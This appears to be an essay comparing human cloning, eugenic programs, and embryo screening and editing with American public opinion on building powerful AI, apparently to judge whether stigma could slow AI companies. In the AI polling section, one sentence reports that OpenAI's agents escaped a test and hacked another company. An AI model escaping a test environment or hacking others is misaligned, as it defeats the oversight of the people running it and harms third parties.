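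An attempt to clone a person would put several people at risk. Egg donors would have to take hormones and undergo a minor operation, and many surrogates would miscarry. Among cloned monkey fetuses that died in the womb, about half had died by day 60. Among those conceived in the laboratory by injecting a sperm into an egg, it took until about day 130 for half of the deaths to occur. Earlier losses are probably less dangerous to the mother. The greatest risk would fall on any child born alive, because cloned animals have died of defects within days or months of birth. Liao and colleagues put the usual live birth rate for cloned mammals at 1 to 3 per cent, though cattle do better.

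### Danger, demand and IVF

Poor odds alone do not always deter doctors. In the decade before the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF) was born in 1978, Robert Edwards and Patrick Steptoe transferred more than a hundred embryos for two live births. They kept going even though many people condemned their work. But most of their attempts failed before a pregnancy began, whereas a cloning clinic would have to expect late miscarriages and dying newborns. That prospect could lead even a doctor with no moral objection to cloning to refuse. Danger does not explain everyone's restraint, since Antinori and Zavos were evidently willing to take the risk, but very few others seem to have been.

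Demand was also small. Grace guesses that human cloning has substantial economic value, but it is hard to see where most of that value would come from. A clone would take about twenty years to grow up and might not share the original's talents or ambitions. Most infertile couples would rather have a child related to both of them, and since the early 1990s doctors have helped many men with very few sperm to father children by injecting a single sperm into an egg. Others can use donated eggs or sperm. The remaining demand would come from people who have no usable eggs or sperm and reject donors, some bereaved parents, and a few rich people who want a copy of themselves.

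This explains why there is no cloning industry better than it explains why there are no proven cases, because a clinic could survive on a few rich customers. Someone may have succeeded in secret, since a family with a cloned child would have good reason to hide it. But given what happened to the monkeys, that would have taken a lot of luck or many surrogates.

### The same technique in animals

Animal cloning is the best available comparison, because companies do it by nuclear transfer for paying customers. ViaGen Pets & Equine, a Texas company, clones cats, dogs and horses, and charges tens of thousands of dollars to clone a pet. It has also worked with conservationists. *Endangered Przewalski's Horse, Equus przewalskii, Cloned from Historically Cryopreserved Cells* describes how the company thawed cells from a zoo's collection, fused them with the eggs of domestic horses and placed 11 embryos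 in 11 surrogate mares.

Pet cloning shows that people will pay for a genetic copy of an animal they love, even though the copy starts life as a newborn and may behave differently. It also shows that disapproval alone need not stop a business. Gallup's *Moral Acceptability Falls for Several Behaviors* (2026) reports that only 27 per cent of Americans accepted cloning animals, the lowest share on record, yet cloning companies have found staff, customers and investors.

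However, breeders accept failure rates that would drive most patients away from a fertility clinic. In *Successful cloning of an adult breeding boar*, researchers transferred 1,187 embryos to four sows, two of which gave birth to a total of six healthy piglets. The success rate was about 0.5 per cent, yet the researchers concluded that cloning might be a safe and effective way to expand the breed. The comparison with animal breeding therefore shows that some people want clones and that nuclear transfer is useful, but it cannot show whether disgust or danger did more to keep cloning out of human medicine.

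Cloning for stem cells is a closer comparison because it uses human eggs and human DNA. It has been controversial, and researchers have struggled to find enough donated eggs. Some tried to avoid the shortage by putting human nuclei into cow and rabbit eggs, according to *Moving Human Embryonic Stem Cells from Legislature to Lab*. But the work was respectable enough that in 2005 the South Korean veterinarian Hwang Woo-suk was a national hero for claiming to have grown stem cells from cloned human embryos, and the country issued a postage stamp to celebrate. He was disgraced when his university found that he had fabricated the results, and he later went into business cloning dogs.

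Research on human stem cells continued after Hwang was discredited, although many laboratories turned to a newer method that reprograms adult cells without using eggs. Governments, scientists and the public evidently distinguished cloning a cell from cloning a child. That distinction would fit either a taboo against making a person by cloning or a concern that the child would be injured.

### What Americans think

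American opposition to human cloning has been broad and stable since at least 2001, even as scientists have learned to clone more species. In Gallup's annual series, 7 per cent of Americans called cloning humans morally acceptable in 2001. The share rose to a high of 16 per cent in 2018 and had fallen back to 9 per cent by May 2026, when 86 per cent called it morally wrong. This stability suggests that danger is not the public's only objection, since opinion might otherwise have softened as cloning advanced. But the series does not prove that the objection has nothing to do with safety, because few people would have followed the success rates closely, and a healthy cloned macaque is not much reassurance about a human baby.

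The taboo on human cloning also crosses party lines. In 2026 Democrats were 55 percentage points more likely than Republicans to accept abortion, while acceptance of human cloning was similarly low among supporters of both parties. When banks turned away payday lenders and gun shops, members of Congress defended them, but a cloning clinic could not count on such support from either party.

IVF suggests that this kind of opposition can fade once people see a healthy child. Many commentators predicted terrible consequences from IVF, but the first baby was an ordinary girl, and Gallup reports that Americans now widely accept the procedure. Nobody has presented a healthy cloned child. By prohibiting cloning early, governments may have prevented the event most likely to weaken the taboo, though an early attempt would more likely have ended in a tragedy that strengthened it.

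### Companies near the line

No company or laboratory is openly trying to make a cloned child, but in 2026 a company and an entrepreneur each used the word "clone" to attract attention. In February, Clonell Therapeutics' *Would You Clone Yourself for a Cure?* (2026) promoted "human cloning" as a treatment for 34 conditions, including ageing. The South Korean company was offering stem cells and said it would never create a human clone. In July, the American entrepreneur Bryan Johnson, known for his attempts to avoid ageing, announced that he had cloned himself. He later clarified that "baby Bryan" was a collection of reprogrammed cells in a laboratory, according to The Express Tribune's *Bryan Johnson claims he has 'cloned' himself using stem cells* (2026).

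R3 Bio, a Californian start-up, is a more serious case. In March 2026 it announced that it had raised money to grow monkey "organ sacks", bodies without sentience that could replace animals in laboratory tests. An investigation by *MIT Technology Review*, the opening of which was republished by the Center for Genetics and Society, reported that the company's founder, John Schloendorn, had also pitched "brainless clones" of people as a source of spare organs and had speculated about moving an ageing person's brain into a younger clone. According to Silicon Canals, the investigation also cited a 2023 letter, signed by Schloendorn, about "body replacement cloning".

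R3 Bio denied that it intended to create human clones. But its co-founder, Alice Gilman, told the magazine that the team reserved the right to hold "hypothetical futuristic discussions", according to Futurism's *A Startup Has Been Quietly Pitching Cloned Human Bodies*. Improbable Research's *How to Not Say No, Corporately* (2026) pointed out that a later company statement did not address whether the press coverage was accurate. The magazine found no evidence that R3 Bio had cloned a person, or any animal larger than a rodent, according to the Ukrainian version in Інше ТВ's *Біснуваті старці хочуть жити вічно* (2026).

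According to the same report, a small circle of life-extension enthusiasts had kept such plans quiet because they feared lurid headlines and public anger would ruin them. This is some of the most direct evidence that stigma affects what people do about human cloning, since the plans were too speculative for a failed experiment to have deterred anyone. Secrecy makes it harder to recruit staff and raise money, but the stigma did not stop Schloendorn from looking for investors. The technical obstacles are also formidable. Artificial wombs do not exist, so the first bodies would need surrogates, and Cibelli told *MIT Technology Review* that someone would have to persuade a woman to carry an abnormal fetus.

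Respectable scientists have publicly discussed a related idea. In *Ethically Sourced “Spare” Human Bodies Could Revolutionize Medicine*, Charlesworth, Greely and Nakauchi (2025) considered using stem cells to make human "bodyoids" that could never be conscious and could supply organs for transplant, though they acknowledged substantial ethical concerns. The prohibition on cloning people clearly covers a cloned child because everyone agrees that a child is a person. A body that could never be conscious is harder to classify, so someone who wanted to grow one could argue that the prohibition does not apply.

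## Eugenic programs: a respected practice that became disgraced

Eugenics, the attempt to improve a population's heredity by influencing who has children, was respectable for about half a century before it was disgraced, whereas human cloning was in disgrace almost as soon as the public heard it might be possible. Scientists, judges and prime ministers supported eugenics, and governments in North America, Europe and Asia sterilized people in its name. Its history is good evidence that people can come to despise something they once admired. But the change took longer than people usually remember, and some of the aims of eugenics have survived.

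### A respectable science

Francis Galton, an English scientist and a cousin of Charles Darwin, coined the word "eugenics" in 1883. He left University College London the money for a professorship of eugenics. The statistician Karl Pearson took up the post in 1911, and Ronald Fisher, one of the founders of modern statistics, succeeded him in 1933. In the United States, the biologist Charles Davenport opened the Eugenics Record Office in 1910 with money from a railway magnate's widow, and the Carnegie Institution later took over the funding. By the late 1920s, hundreds of American college courses covered eugenics.

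Eugenics had supporters across the political spectrum. Winston Churchill, then a Liberal minister, was a vice-president of the first international eugenics congress, held in London in 1912, and the former Conservative prime minister Arthur Balfour spoke at its opening dinner. The socialists Sidney and Beatrice Webb also supported eugenics. In Sweden, politicians from across parliament backed a state institute for racial biology, which opened in 1922.

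Galton mostly hoped to encourage gifted people to marry each other and have large families, but governments found it easier to stop other people from having children.

### Sterilization by law

Indiana passed the first sterilization law in 1907, and more than 30 American states eventually had one. The US Supreme Court approved the practice in *Buck v. Bell* (1927). Carrie Buck was a teenager whose foster family had her committed to a Virginia institution for "feebleminded" people after she became pregnant. She said a relative of the foster family had raped her. Her mother already lived at the institution, and a witness testified that Buck's baby daughter was not quite normal either, though the girl later made the honour roll at school. The court ruled against Buck eight to one, and Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote, "Three generations of imbeciles are enough." The legal historian Paul Lombardo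 later showed that Buck's own lawyer was close to the institution's management and barely defended her.

Germany's sterilization law of July 1933 drew partly on American models. Special courts, each with two doctors and a judge, ordered sterilization for conditions including schizophrenia, epilepsy, deafness and alcoholism. The American figures below come from Philip Reilly's *The Surgical Solution* (1991), the German figures from research by the historian Gisela Bock, and the Swedish figures from research by the historians Gunnar Broberg and Mattias Tydén. The shares are rough calculations based on the German population in 1933 and the American and Swedish populations in 1950.

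| Country | Years | People sterilized | Share of population | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1907 to 1970s | over 60,000 | 0.04% | Reilly |
| Germany | 1934 to 1945 | about 400,000 | 0.6% | Bock |
| Sweden | 1935 to 1975 | about 63,000 | 0.9% | Broberg and Tydén |

Sweden's share is the highest, but its program ran for four decades and many of the women wanted sterilization, especially in later years. Others signed the form because it was required for an abortion or for release from an institution. Nobody knows exactly how many Swedes the authorities coerced.

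### How eugenics lost its standing

Some of the earliest damage to the reputation of eugenics came from geneticists. Thomas Hunt Morgan, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on chromosomes, left a eugenics committee in 1915 because he thought its members were making reckless claims. In 1927 the biologist Raymond Pearl, a former supporter, published an attack on the movement's standards of evidence. Reviewers for the Carnegie Institution found the Eugenics Record Office's files scientifically worthless in 1935, and the office closed in 1939. But many of these critics objected to the methods more than the aim. In 1939, prominent geneticists who still hoped to improve human heredity signed a manifesto saying that societies first had to give everyone similar living conditions.

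This criticism did little to stop the operations, and American doctors sterilized more people each year in the 1930s than in the 1920s. Legislators did not read genetics journals, and institutions had their own reasons for sterilizing patients, such as being able to discharge them without fear that the state would have to support their future children.

Catholic opposition had clearer political effects. Pope Pius XI condemned compulsory sterilization in an encyclical of December 1930. The following July, the British House of Commons rejected a voluntary sterilization bill by 167 votes to 89. Catholics campaigned against the bill, as did Labour members who suspected doctors would use it on the poor. Britain, where the eugenics movement began, never passed a sterilization law. Eugenics was still respectable when its opponents won there, which suggests that an organised minority can block a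 practice without first making it shameful.

Nazi Germany then murdered some 200,000 or more disabled and mentally ill people, many of them in gas chambers, and went on to kill millions of Jews and others it called racially inferior. Eugenicists in other countries have been associated with these crimes ever since. But at the Nuremberg trials, defence lawyers pointed out that the United States also had sterilization laws, which its Supreme Court had approved. The Allies punished doctors for murder and cruel experiments, but did not treat sterilization for hereditary disease as a crime in itself. The West German parliament did not condemn the 1933 sterilization law as a Nazi injustice until 1988.

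### Sterilization after 1945

Most eugenic programs continued after the war, so the Nazi example was not enough to end them. Sterilizations in Sweden peaked in the late 1940s, and the country's sterilization law lasted until 1975. North Carolina sterilized about 7,600 people between 1929 and 1974, more than 70 per cent of them after 1945. Japan passed its Eugenic Protection Law in 1948, and doctors there had sterilized about 25,000 people by 1996, when parliament removed the eugenic provisions. About 16,500 of those people had not consented. American sterilizations fell during the war, but Reilly attributes this partly to a shortage of surgeons.

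Respectable people went on using the word as well. In 1946 the economist John Maynard Keynes told the British Eugenics Society that eugenics was "the most important, significant and, I would add, genuine branch of sociology". Institutions changed their names gradually and mostly long after the war:

- The journal *Annals of Eugenics* became *Annals of Human Genetics* in 1954.
- University College London renamed Galton's professorship in 1963.
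- *Eugenics Quarterly*, an American journal that had started only in 1954, became *Social Biology* in 1969.
- The American Eugenics Society changed its name in the early 1970s.
- The British Eugenics Society became the Galton Institute in 1989, and dropped Galton's name as well in 2021.

Some of these changes reflected a real change of mind. Lionel Penrose, who held the London professorship when *Annals of Eugenics* changed its name, disliked eugenics and studied the causes of mental disability. Others look more like attempts to escape the stigma. Frederick Osborn, a leader of the American society, wrote in 1968, "Eugenic goals are most likely to be attained under a name other than eugenics."

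The patients' rights and civil rights movements did more to end the operations. In 1973 a federally funded clinic in Alabama sterilized two Black sisters, aged 12 and 14, whose mother had marked the consent form with an X because she could not read it. The family sued. A federal judge found that some poor patients had agreed to sterilization because officials threatened to take away their welfare benefits, and the government wrote new rules on consent. Several states repealed their laws in the same decade, though Oregon performed its last compulsory sterilization in 1981. By then many Americans distrusted doctors' authority over powerless people, partly because newspapers had exposed the Tuskegee syphilis study in 1972.

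The Nazi example probably had its greatest effect later, when campaigners could cite it. It did not persuade legislators in 1945, but a politician who defended compulsory sterilization in 1973 had to explain how it differed from what Hitler had done. Prestige did not protect eugenics, and it may not protect AI research, which people now admire. But it took decades of work by opponents, and atrocities on the scale of the Nazis', to discredit eugenics.

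### Would it have worked?

In 1917 the geneticist Reginald Punnett calculated how long it would take to eliminate feeblemindedness, which many eugenicists thought was caused by a single recessive gene, so that a person would need two copies to be affected. Let *q* be the share of all copies of the gene that are faulty. Then *q*² of the population has two faulty copies and is affected. If no affected person ever has children, the share after *n* generations is

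*qₙ* = *q₀* / (1 + *nq₀*).

If 1 person in 100 is affected, *q₀* is 0.1. To reduce the rate to 1 in 10,000, *q* has to fall to 0.01, which takes 90 generations, or more than 2,000 years. It takes this long because most of the faulty copies are in healthy people who carry only one. When 1 person in 10,000 is affected, about 1 in 50 is a carrier, and sterilizing affected people doesn't stop carriers from passing on the faulty copy.

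Fisher replied in 1924 that selection would work faster if many genes were involved or if affected people tended to marry each other. He was right that intelligence depends on many genes, but the gains would still have been small. If a government sterilized the 2 per cent of people with the lowest IQs in every generation, it would raise the average IQ of those who could still have children by about 0.7 points. If their children inherited half of that advantage, the next generation would gain less than 0.4 points. The United States sterilized about 0.04 per cent of its population, and chose many of these people, like Carrie Buck, because they were poor or had had a child outside marriage.

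The psychiatrists E. Fuller Torrey and Robert Yolken estimated in 2010 that the Nazis sterilized or killed at least 73 per cent of Germans with schizophrenia. Yet new cases were common in Germany after the war.

Livestock breeders have changed animals a great deal by controlling mating over many generations, so a far more ruthless state might have achieved more than these programs did. But nobody alive at the time would have benefited much, so governments gave up little of value when they ended the programs. Eugenics is therefore a poor example of people renouncing something that works and is profitable, since it had no shareholders to defend it or customers to miss it.

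### What continued

China passed a law on maternal and infant health in 1994. The law required couples to have a medical examination before marriage, and if a doctor found a serious hereditary disease that made having children inadvisable, they could marry only if they agreed to long-term contraception or sterilization. An earlier draft had used the term *yousheng*, which translators rendered as "eugenics", and officials changed the title after protests abroad. The Chinese term can also mean "healthy birth", and it does not carry the same disgrace as the English word. Some foreign geneticists boycotted a congress in Beijing in 1998 because of the law. China made the examinations voluntary in 2003.

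Disability campaigners often see prenatal screening as eugenics too. Doctors can detect Down syndrome as early as ten weeks into pregnancy, according to *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do* (Porneso, 2026). In Denmark, which offers screening to every pregnant woman, almost all who receive the diagnosis end the pregnancy. Critics argue that a health service that organises and pays for screening is still deciding which people should be born. Defenders answer that no official orders anyone to have the test or act on the result. The critics are right that thousands of private choices can have much the same result as a policy. But the campaigns of the 1970s established a rule about consent, and screening with proper consent does not violate it.

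### Ranking embryos for parents

Doctors have tested IVF embryos for single-gene diseases for decades. Polygenic embryo screening ranks embryos by a score that combines many small genetic effects. *PEStimate*, a paper on a tool for predicting the results of this screening, describes the score as a weighted count of the risk-associated gene variants an embryo carries. Companies offer scores for heart disease, diabetes, schizophrenia and several cancers. Some, such as Nucleus Genomics, also predict intelligence, height or eye colour (CBS News, *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing*, 2026).

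How much parents gain depends on how well the score predicts a trait and how many embryos they have. For IQ, the expected gain in points from choosing the top-scoring embryo is roughly

*k* × 15 × √(*R*²/2),

where 15 is the standard deviation of IQ, *R*² is the share of the population's differences in IQ that the score predicts, and *k* depends on the number of embryos. The 2 is there because scores vary only about half as much among siblings as among strangers. Astral Codex Ten's *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* notes that scores often predict only a few per cent of the differences in a trait. If the figure is 5 per cent and there are five embryos, *k* is about 1.16 and the expected gain is 2.8 points. A 2019 study by the geneticist Shai Carmi and colleagues arrived at a similar figure of about 2.5 points. Ordinary siblings typically differ by about 12, so parents could easily pick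 the top-scoring embryo and get the less clever child.

Even this may be too generous, because some scores pick up social advantages as well as biology. People with similar genes often live in similar places and circumstances. Companies can address this problem by testing their scores on siblings, who grew up in the same family, and Herasight, based in North Carolina, says it has done so for 17 diseases. Herasight's *Building Better Scores For Embryo Screening* claims that screening can substantially reduce the risk of diabetes, heart disease and certain cancers, particularly in families with a history of them. Live Science's *New tech allows parents to 'score' IVF embryos for desirable traits* reports that the scores work less well for people without European ancestry.

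Independent researchers are less enthusiastic. *A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening* compared choosing embryos by breast cancer score with the standard method of grading how healthy they look. The chosen embryos typically differed by only 10 to 12 points in score ranking, and nobody knows whether that would affect a child's health. Most of the evidence still comes from modelling rather than children, according to *Foretelling the Future*. A large relative reduction can also be small in absolute terms. If a disease affects 1 person in 100, cutting the risk by 30 per cent would spare 3 children in 1,000.

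*Parents Are Paying $50,000 to Pick Their Babies' Eye Color and IQ* (Small, 2026) reports prices of up to $50,000. Parents also need IVF, which costs tens of thousands of dollars per cycle in the United States, according to Live Science. Testing is becoming cheaper. GenEmbryomics and Genomic Prediction (2026) announced a test that reads an embryo's whole genome for less than $500, though they said it did not yet offer polygenic scores.

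In December 2025 the American Society for Reproductive Medicine (ASRM) concluded that polygenic screening of embryos was not ready for clinical use and that clinics should not offer it for now (ASRM 2025). Its ethics committee went further on nonmedical traits. *Use of preimplantation genetic testing for polygenic disorders (PGT-P)* (2025) says the test should not be used to select them at all and declines to discuss the subject further. This refusal resembles what Tetlock found, since the committee treats choosing a tall or clever child as outside medicine rather than as a service with benefits and drawbacks.

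But a company can operate without the profession's approval if it has some willing clinics and enough customers. Many prospective parents tell researchers they are interested. Live Science quotes Stephen Hsu, a physicist who co-founded Genomic Prediction, as saying that people would be interested in a test that gave them a child with three times the chance of getting into MIT. He is probably right about the demand, although the scores cannot support any such promise.

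### Editing embryos

Editing would change an embryo, whereas screening can only choose among the embryos a couple already has. Crispr, a tool that scientists began using on genes in the early 2010s, cuts a chosen stretch of DNA so that the cell can repair or replace it. If someone edits an embryo early enough, the change and any mistakes can reach every cell in the child's body and pass to the child's descendants.

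In 2015 the organisers of an international summit declared that it would be irresponsible to edit embryos for a pregnancy until the technique was safe and society broadly agreed on its use. Three years later He Jiankui, a researcher in Shenzhen, announced that he had edited embryos that became twin girls. He had tried to protect them from HIV by altering CCR5, the gene for a protein that HIV uses to enter cells. A healthy child can avoid HIV without this, so the twins ran an unknown risk for very little benefit.

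The biologists David Baltimore and Robin Lovell-Badge describe the reaction in their chapter of Jamieson, Kearney and Mazza's *Realizing the Promise and Minimizing the Perils of AI for Science* (2025). They had invited He Jiankui to speak at the next summit in Hong Kong before they knew about the twins, and kept him on the programme after they found out. As soon as he finished, Baltimore told the audience that the experiment was irresponsible and that scientists had failed to regulate themselves. A Chinese court later sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison.

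Baltimore and Lovell-Badge knew of no further attempts when they wrote, but they were reluctant to credit the summits' statements for this. Prison was an obvious deterrent, and most scientists still thought editing too dangerous. Grace counts the genetic manipulation of humans among the valuable technologies that people have barely pursued. It will matter much more if editing becomes safe, but its present value is doubtful. Most couples who carry a single-gene disease can use ordinary embryo testing to find an embryo without it, and nobody knows how to edit the thousands of variants that affect intelligence.

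Several companies are now trying to make embryo editing safe. Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance* names three American start-ups that were exploring it in 2025: Bootstrap Bio, Manhattan Genomics and Preventive. Origo's *Jön az à la carte-bébik kora* (2026) reports that Preventive has raised about $30 million from investors including Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and that editing might cost as little as $5,000. Manhattan Genomics, named after the project that built the atomic bomb, closed in March 2026 after its founders fell out. One of them, Cathy Tie, then started Origin Genomics in New York.

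A reporter visited Origin's laboratory for NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026). The company extracts stem cells from donated embryos and tests its gene editors on them. Three of the embryos came from Nicole and Asaf Ezra, who have also invested in the company. Nicole has an inherited condition that causes bowel growths that can become cancerous, and surgeons removed most of her large intestine when she was 13. After several rounds of IVF, the couple had found only one embryo without the mutation, and that pregnancy ended in a miscarriage, so editing might be very valuable to them.

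Tie hopes to produce enough evidence to persuade Congress to end a ban that stops the Food and Drug Administration from considering experiments with pregnancies from edited embryos. She told NPR that if the technology proves safe, it would be unethical not to pursue it. Her argument presents the choice as between a ban and sick children, which makes the harms and benefits respectable to discuss. Critics doubt that preventing disease is the real goal. Fyodor Urnov, who studies gene editing at Berkeley, told NPR that the companies were "really in the business of embryo — and thus ultimately baby — improvement". Tie denies that this is true of Origin.

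Stigma still affects how people in the field behave. About 100 people attended a June 2025 meeting in Berkeley on genetically engineering embryos and related subjects. Undark reports that the organisers forbade them to reveal who had spoken or attended. But the organisers also wanted investors to meet companies, and later put some of the talks online.

### Is it eugenics?

People who call embryo screening eugenics point out that a company that ranks embryos by IQ shares Galton's goal of better heredity. They also doubt that parents will stay free to refuse. Fechtel (2026), in *Is Your Embryo Harvard Material?*, argues that screening companies pressure parents to help their children compete from the beginning of life. If all wealthy families screened their embryos, other parents might feel that they were failing their children by not doing so. Katie Hasson of the Center for Genetics and Society,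 a watchdog group, told NPR she was horrified by some investors' vision of mass-produced, engineered people.

The philosopher Nicholas Agar has defended what he calls "liberal eugenics", in which the state stays neutral and parents decide for themselves. Julian Savulescu, also a philosopher, argues that parents have a moral reason to choose the child likely to have the best life. On this view, the old programs were wrong because they used force and relied on racism and bad science, and applying the word "eugenics" to a couple who want to spare their child cancer condemns them without an argument.

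The disagreement over today's fertility services depends on what made eugenics wrong. If it was only coercion, the services differ from eugenics as long as parents can refuse them. If it was also ranking human lives by their heredity, the services have much in common with it. Galton mostly hoped for voluntary measures, so the word "eugenics" accurately describes their aim, but it is misleading when people use it to suggest that a fertility clinic is doing what Virginia did when it forcibly sterilized Carrie Buck.

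The word "eugenics" has not stopped companies from pursuing embryo ranking or embryo editing. Officials who sterilize people need laws, budgets and courts, and voters can take all of these away. Companies can sell embryo ranking as long as they and their customers are willing to ignore disapproval. Professional bodies have condemned both ranking embryos and starting pregnancies with edited ones. In the United States, embryo ranking is legal and parents can buy it. Starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo is illegal there, and the companies that want to sell this are lobbying or doing research. The law may not be the only reason they aren't selling it yet, since editing is also much more dangerous than ranking, but disapproval alone has not kept embryo ranking off the market.

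## What the public thinks of building more powerful AI

AI companies, like the companies that rank embryos, continue despite disapproval, in their case from the general public. Polls in 2026 repeatedly found that most Americans wanted AI to advance more slowly, so a campaign against frontier AI would start with a sympathetic audience. But people can want a company to slow down without thinking its engineers are disgraceful, and pollsters have seldom asked whether they think so.

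### Stop, pause or slow down

In November 2026, *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo 2026) presented a survey of slightly more than 2,000 American adults by Blue Rose Research, a polling firm known for its work for Democrats. In the survey, 58 per cent said they would push a button to stop AI from advancing, but only 45 per cent wanted no superintelligent AI agents (systems that act on their own) to exist at all. So at least 13 per cent would push the button without ruling out superintelligence for good, and a taboo on building it would need their support too.

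Most of the survey's other questions were about futures that AI companies hope for. Sixty-five per cent of respondents opposed a world without work, 20 per cent welcomed it and 15 per cent were unsure. Humans should make all major decisions, according to 68 per cent, and 72 per cent opposed legal rights for AI. Teslo concludes that Americans are rejecting "AI gone right". That is a fair reading of the answers about who should be in charge, but the answers about work are harder to interpret. Some respondents probably imagined losing their wages with nothing certain to replace them, which is not what the companies say they are offering.

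Other pollsters have worded the choice differently. Bryson Gillette, a communications firm, asked about companies building superintelligent AI, which it defined as AI smarter than humans at nearly everything, including research, strategy and persuasion (Mousicos, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, 2026). Quinnipiac University gave people four options for what American AI companies should do (*The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). A survey for Politico asked whether to pause AI development or continue it (The Blaze, *Poll*, 2026), and a Reuters/Ipsos poll asked whether a slowdown would be good or bad (The Straits Times, *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*). A year earlier, the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, asked when anyone should develop superhuman AI.

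| Date | Respondents | Answer | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published November 2026 | just over 2,000 adults | Would push a button to stop AI advancing | 58% | Teslo |
| Late September 2026 | 1,000 registered voters | Oppose companies building superintelligent AI | 58% | Mousicos |
| Published 30 September 2026 | US adults | Stop developing powerful AI until its safety can be evaluated | 30% | Quinnipiac University |
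| Published 30 September 2026 | US adults | Slow down | 47% | Quinnipiac University |
| To 20 September 2026 | 1,277 adults | Slowing down would be good (bad) | 55% (13%) | The Straits Times |
| 13–15 September 2026 | 2,064 adults | Pause (continue) | 48% (31%) | The Blaze |
| 29 September–5 October 2025 | 2,000 adults | No superhuman AI until it is proven safe, or no superhuman AI ever | 64% | Future of Life Institute |

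Many people who say they would stop AI seem to want something milder. When Quinnipiac offered slowing down as an option, only 30 per cent chose stopping, about half the share who would push Blue Rose's button to stop AI. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. The Future of Life Institute's 64 per cent combines people who would never allow superhuman AI, the only group whose view resembles a taboo, with people who would allow it once it was proved safe.

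News organisations and universities with no obvious stake in the answer have found broad support for slowing down AI development, so biased sponsors cannot explain most of that support. Sponsors with a cause may still choose questions that suit it. The campaign group Climate Power (2026), for example, published a Blue Rose survey of 8,559 people in which 69 per cent expected AI more intelligent than humans to be mostly harmful and 17 per cent expected it to be mostly beneficial.

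Most Americans also say that AI is moving too fast. The share was 63 per cent in a February survey reported in Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), 71 per cent in an Economist/YouGov poll covered by Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) in May, and 64 per cent in an October AP-NORC poll reported in Bull's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026). Because these figures come from different pollsters, they do not show that the share rose and then fell.

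### How opinion has changed

Survey answers can show a trend only if the question is worded the same way each time. Since December 2022, Pew Research Center has asked whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes people feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports answers to a yearly question about whether AI does more harm than good. The table shows Pew's figures for all adults, from *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026), beside Gallup's for young adults.

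| Year | More concerned than excited, all adults (Pew Research Center) | More harm than good, ages 18 to 29 (Gallup) |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 38% | no survey |
| 2023 | 52% | 30% |
| 2024 | 51% | 27% |
| 2025 | 50% | 36% |
| 2026 | 52% | 47% |

Concern jumped in the months after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Gallup's measure of concern among all adults fell from 40 per cent in 2023 to 31 per cent in 2025, then rose to 39 per cent in 2026. The public was about as worried in 2026 as three years earlier, although the systems had become far more capable.

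Pew's latest survey was in June, before the public learned that OpenAI's agents had escaped a test and hacked another company, and before an Anthropic researcher resigned, warning that AI could wipe out humanity. Those events seem to have changed public opinion very little. In September, 53 per cent of Quinnipiac's respondents expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, about the same as in March. The share of Reuters/Ipsos respondents who saw AI's effect on society as negative rose from 36 per cent in August to 39 per cent in September, a change small enough to be chance. Polls could not detect within a few weeks whether the events had started a cascade of condemnation.

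### Age, party and sex

Young adults have turned against AI the most. In an ABC/Washington Post/Ipsos poll of 2,545 adults in October 2026, 65 per cent of people under 30 said AI was bad for society, compared with 53 per cent of people aged 40 and over, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. McClain (2026), in *How opinions and use of AI differ by age*, found that young adults were also the most likely to expect AI to affect them badly. Their views may matter more for stigma than the national average, since AI companies recruit heavily among the young. But many young people fear for their own jobs, and someone worried about finding work may be glad of an offer from an AI company. Gallup found that the share of adults under 30 expecting AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 62 to 75 per cent in a year.

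Democrats are more hostile to AI than Republicans. In the ABC poll, 63 per cent of Democrats and 47 per cent of Republicans called AI bad for society, and 40 per cent of Democrats saw a high risk of human extinction, against 24 per cent of Republicans. In the Politico survey, 58 per cent of 2024 Democratic voters wanted a pause, against 44 per cent of Republican voters. The gap is narrower on regulation. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) found that 62 per cent of Democrats and 57 per cent of Republicans wanted strict rules.

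AI companies, unlike cloning clinics, have political defenders. President Trump has called warnings about AI a "hoax", and 80 per cent of Republicans who identify with MAGA approve of how he is handling it. If condemning AI becomes a sign of belonging to one party, people in the other may defend it for that reason alone.

Men and women differ less. In a CBS News (2026) poll of 2,064 adults in May, 77 per cent of men and 78 per cent of women said AI companies were trying to give themselves more power. But women were more likely than men to favour a careful approach to AI in a Fox News poll reported in *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025).

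### Data centres

Data centres are the part of AI development that neighbours can see and hear. In the ABC poll, 72 per cent of people opposed a new one in their own community, as did 58 per cent of Republicans. Nearly as many people, 66 per cent, opposed building data centres anywhere in the United States, which suggests that the opposition is not only about living near one.

Opposition to data centres is the strongest opposition to building anything AI-related in these polls, and it could influence the landowners and local officials AI companies need. But it may have little to do with the danger or morality of AI. Data centres can be noisy, and many people blame them for expensive electricity. If those are the main objections, a company that paid for its own power station and built its data centre out of earshot might satisfy many opponents.

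### Other countries

Most of these polls covered only the United States, where people are unusually worried about AI. When Pew asked its question about concern and excitement in 25 countries in 2025, half of Americans and Italians were more concerned than excited, but only 16 per cent of South Koreans were. Pew did not survey China, but the polling company Ipsos did in 2024. In that survey, 83 per cent of Chinese respondents said that products and services using AI had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39 per cent of Americans.

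The Chinese figure probably overstates enthusiasm for AI. Ipsos used an online panel that was more urban and better educated than the population, and some people may hesitate to criticise a technology their government promotes. Ipsos asked about products, and someone who likes a translation app may still not want superintelligence. Even so, a 44-point gap is too large to dismiss, and it counts against Miller's hope of stigmatizing AI in China as well as the United States.

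### Distrust and moral disapproval

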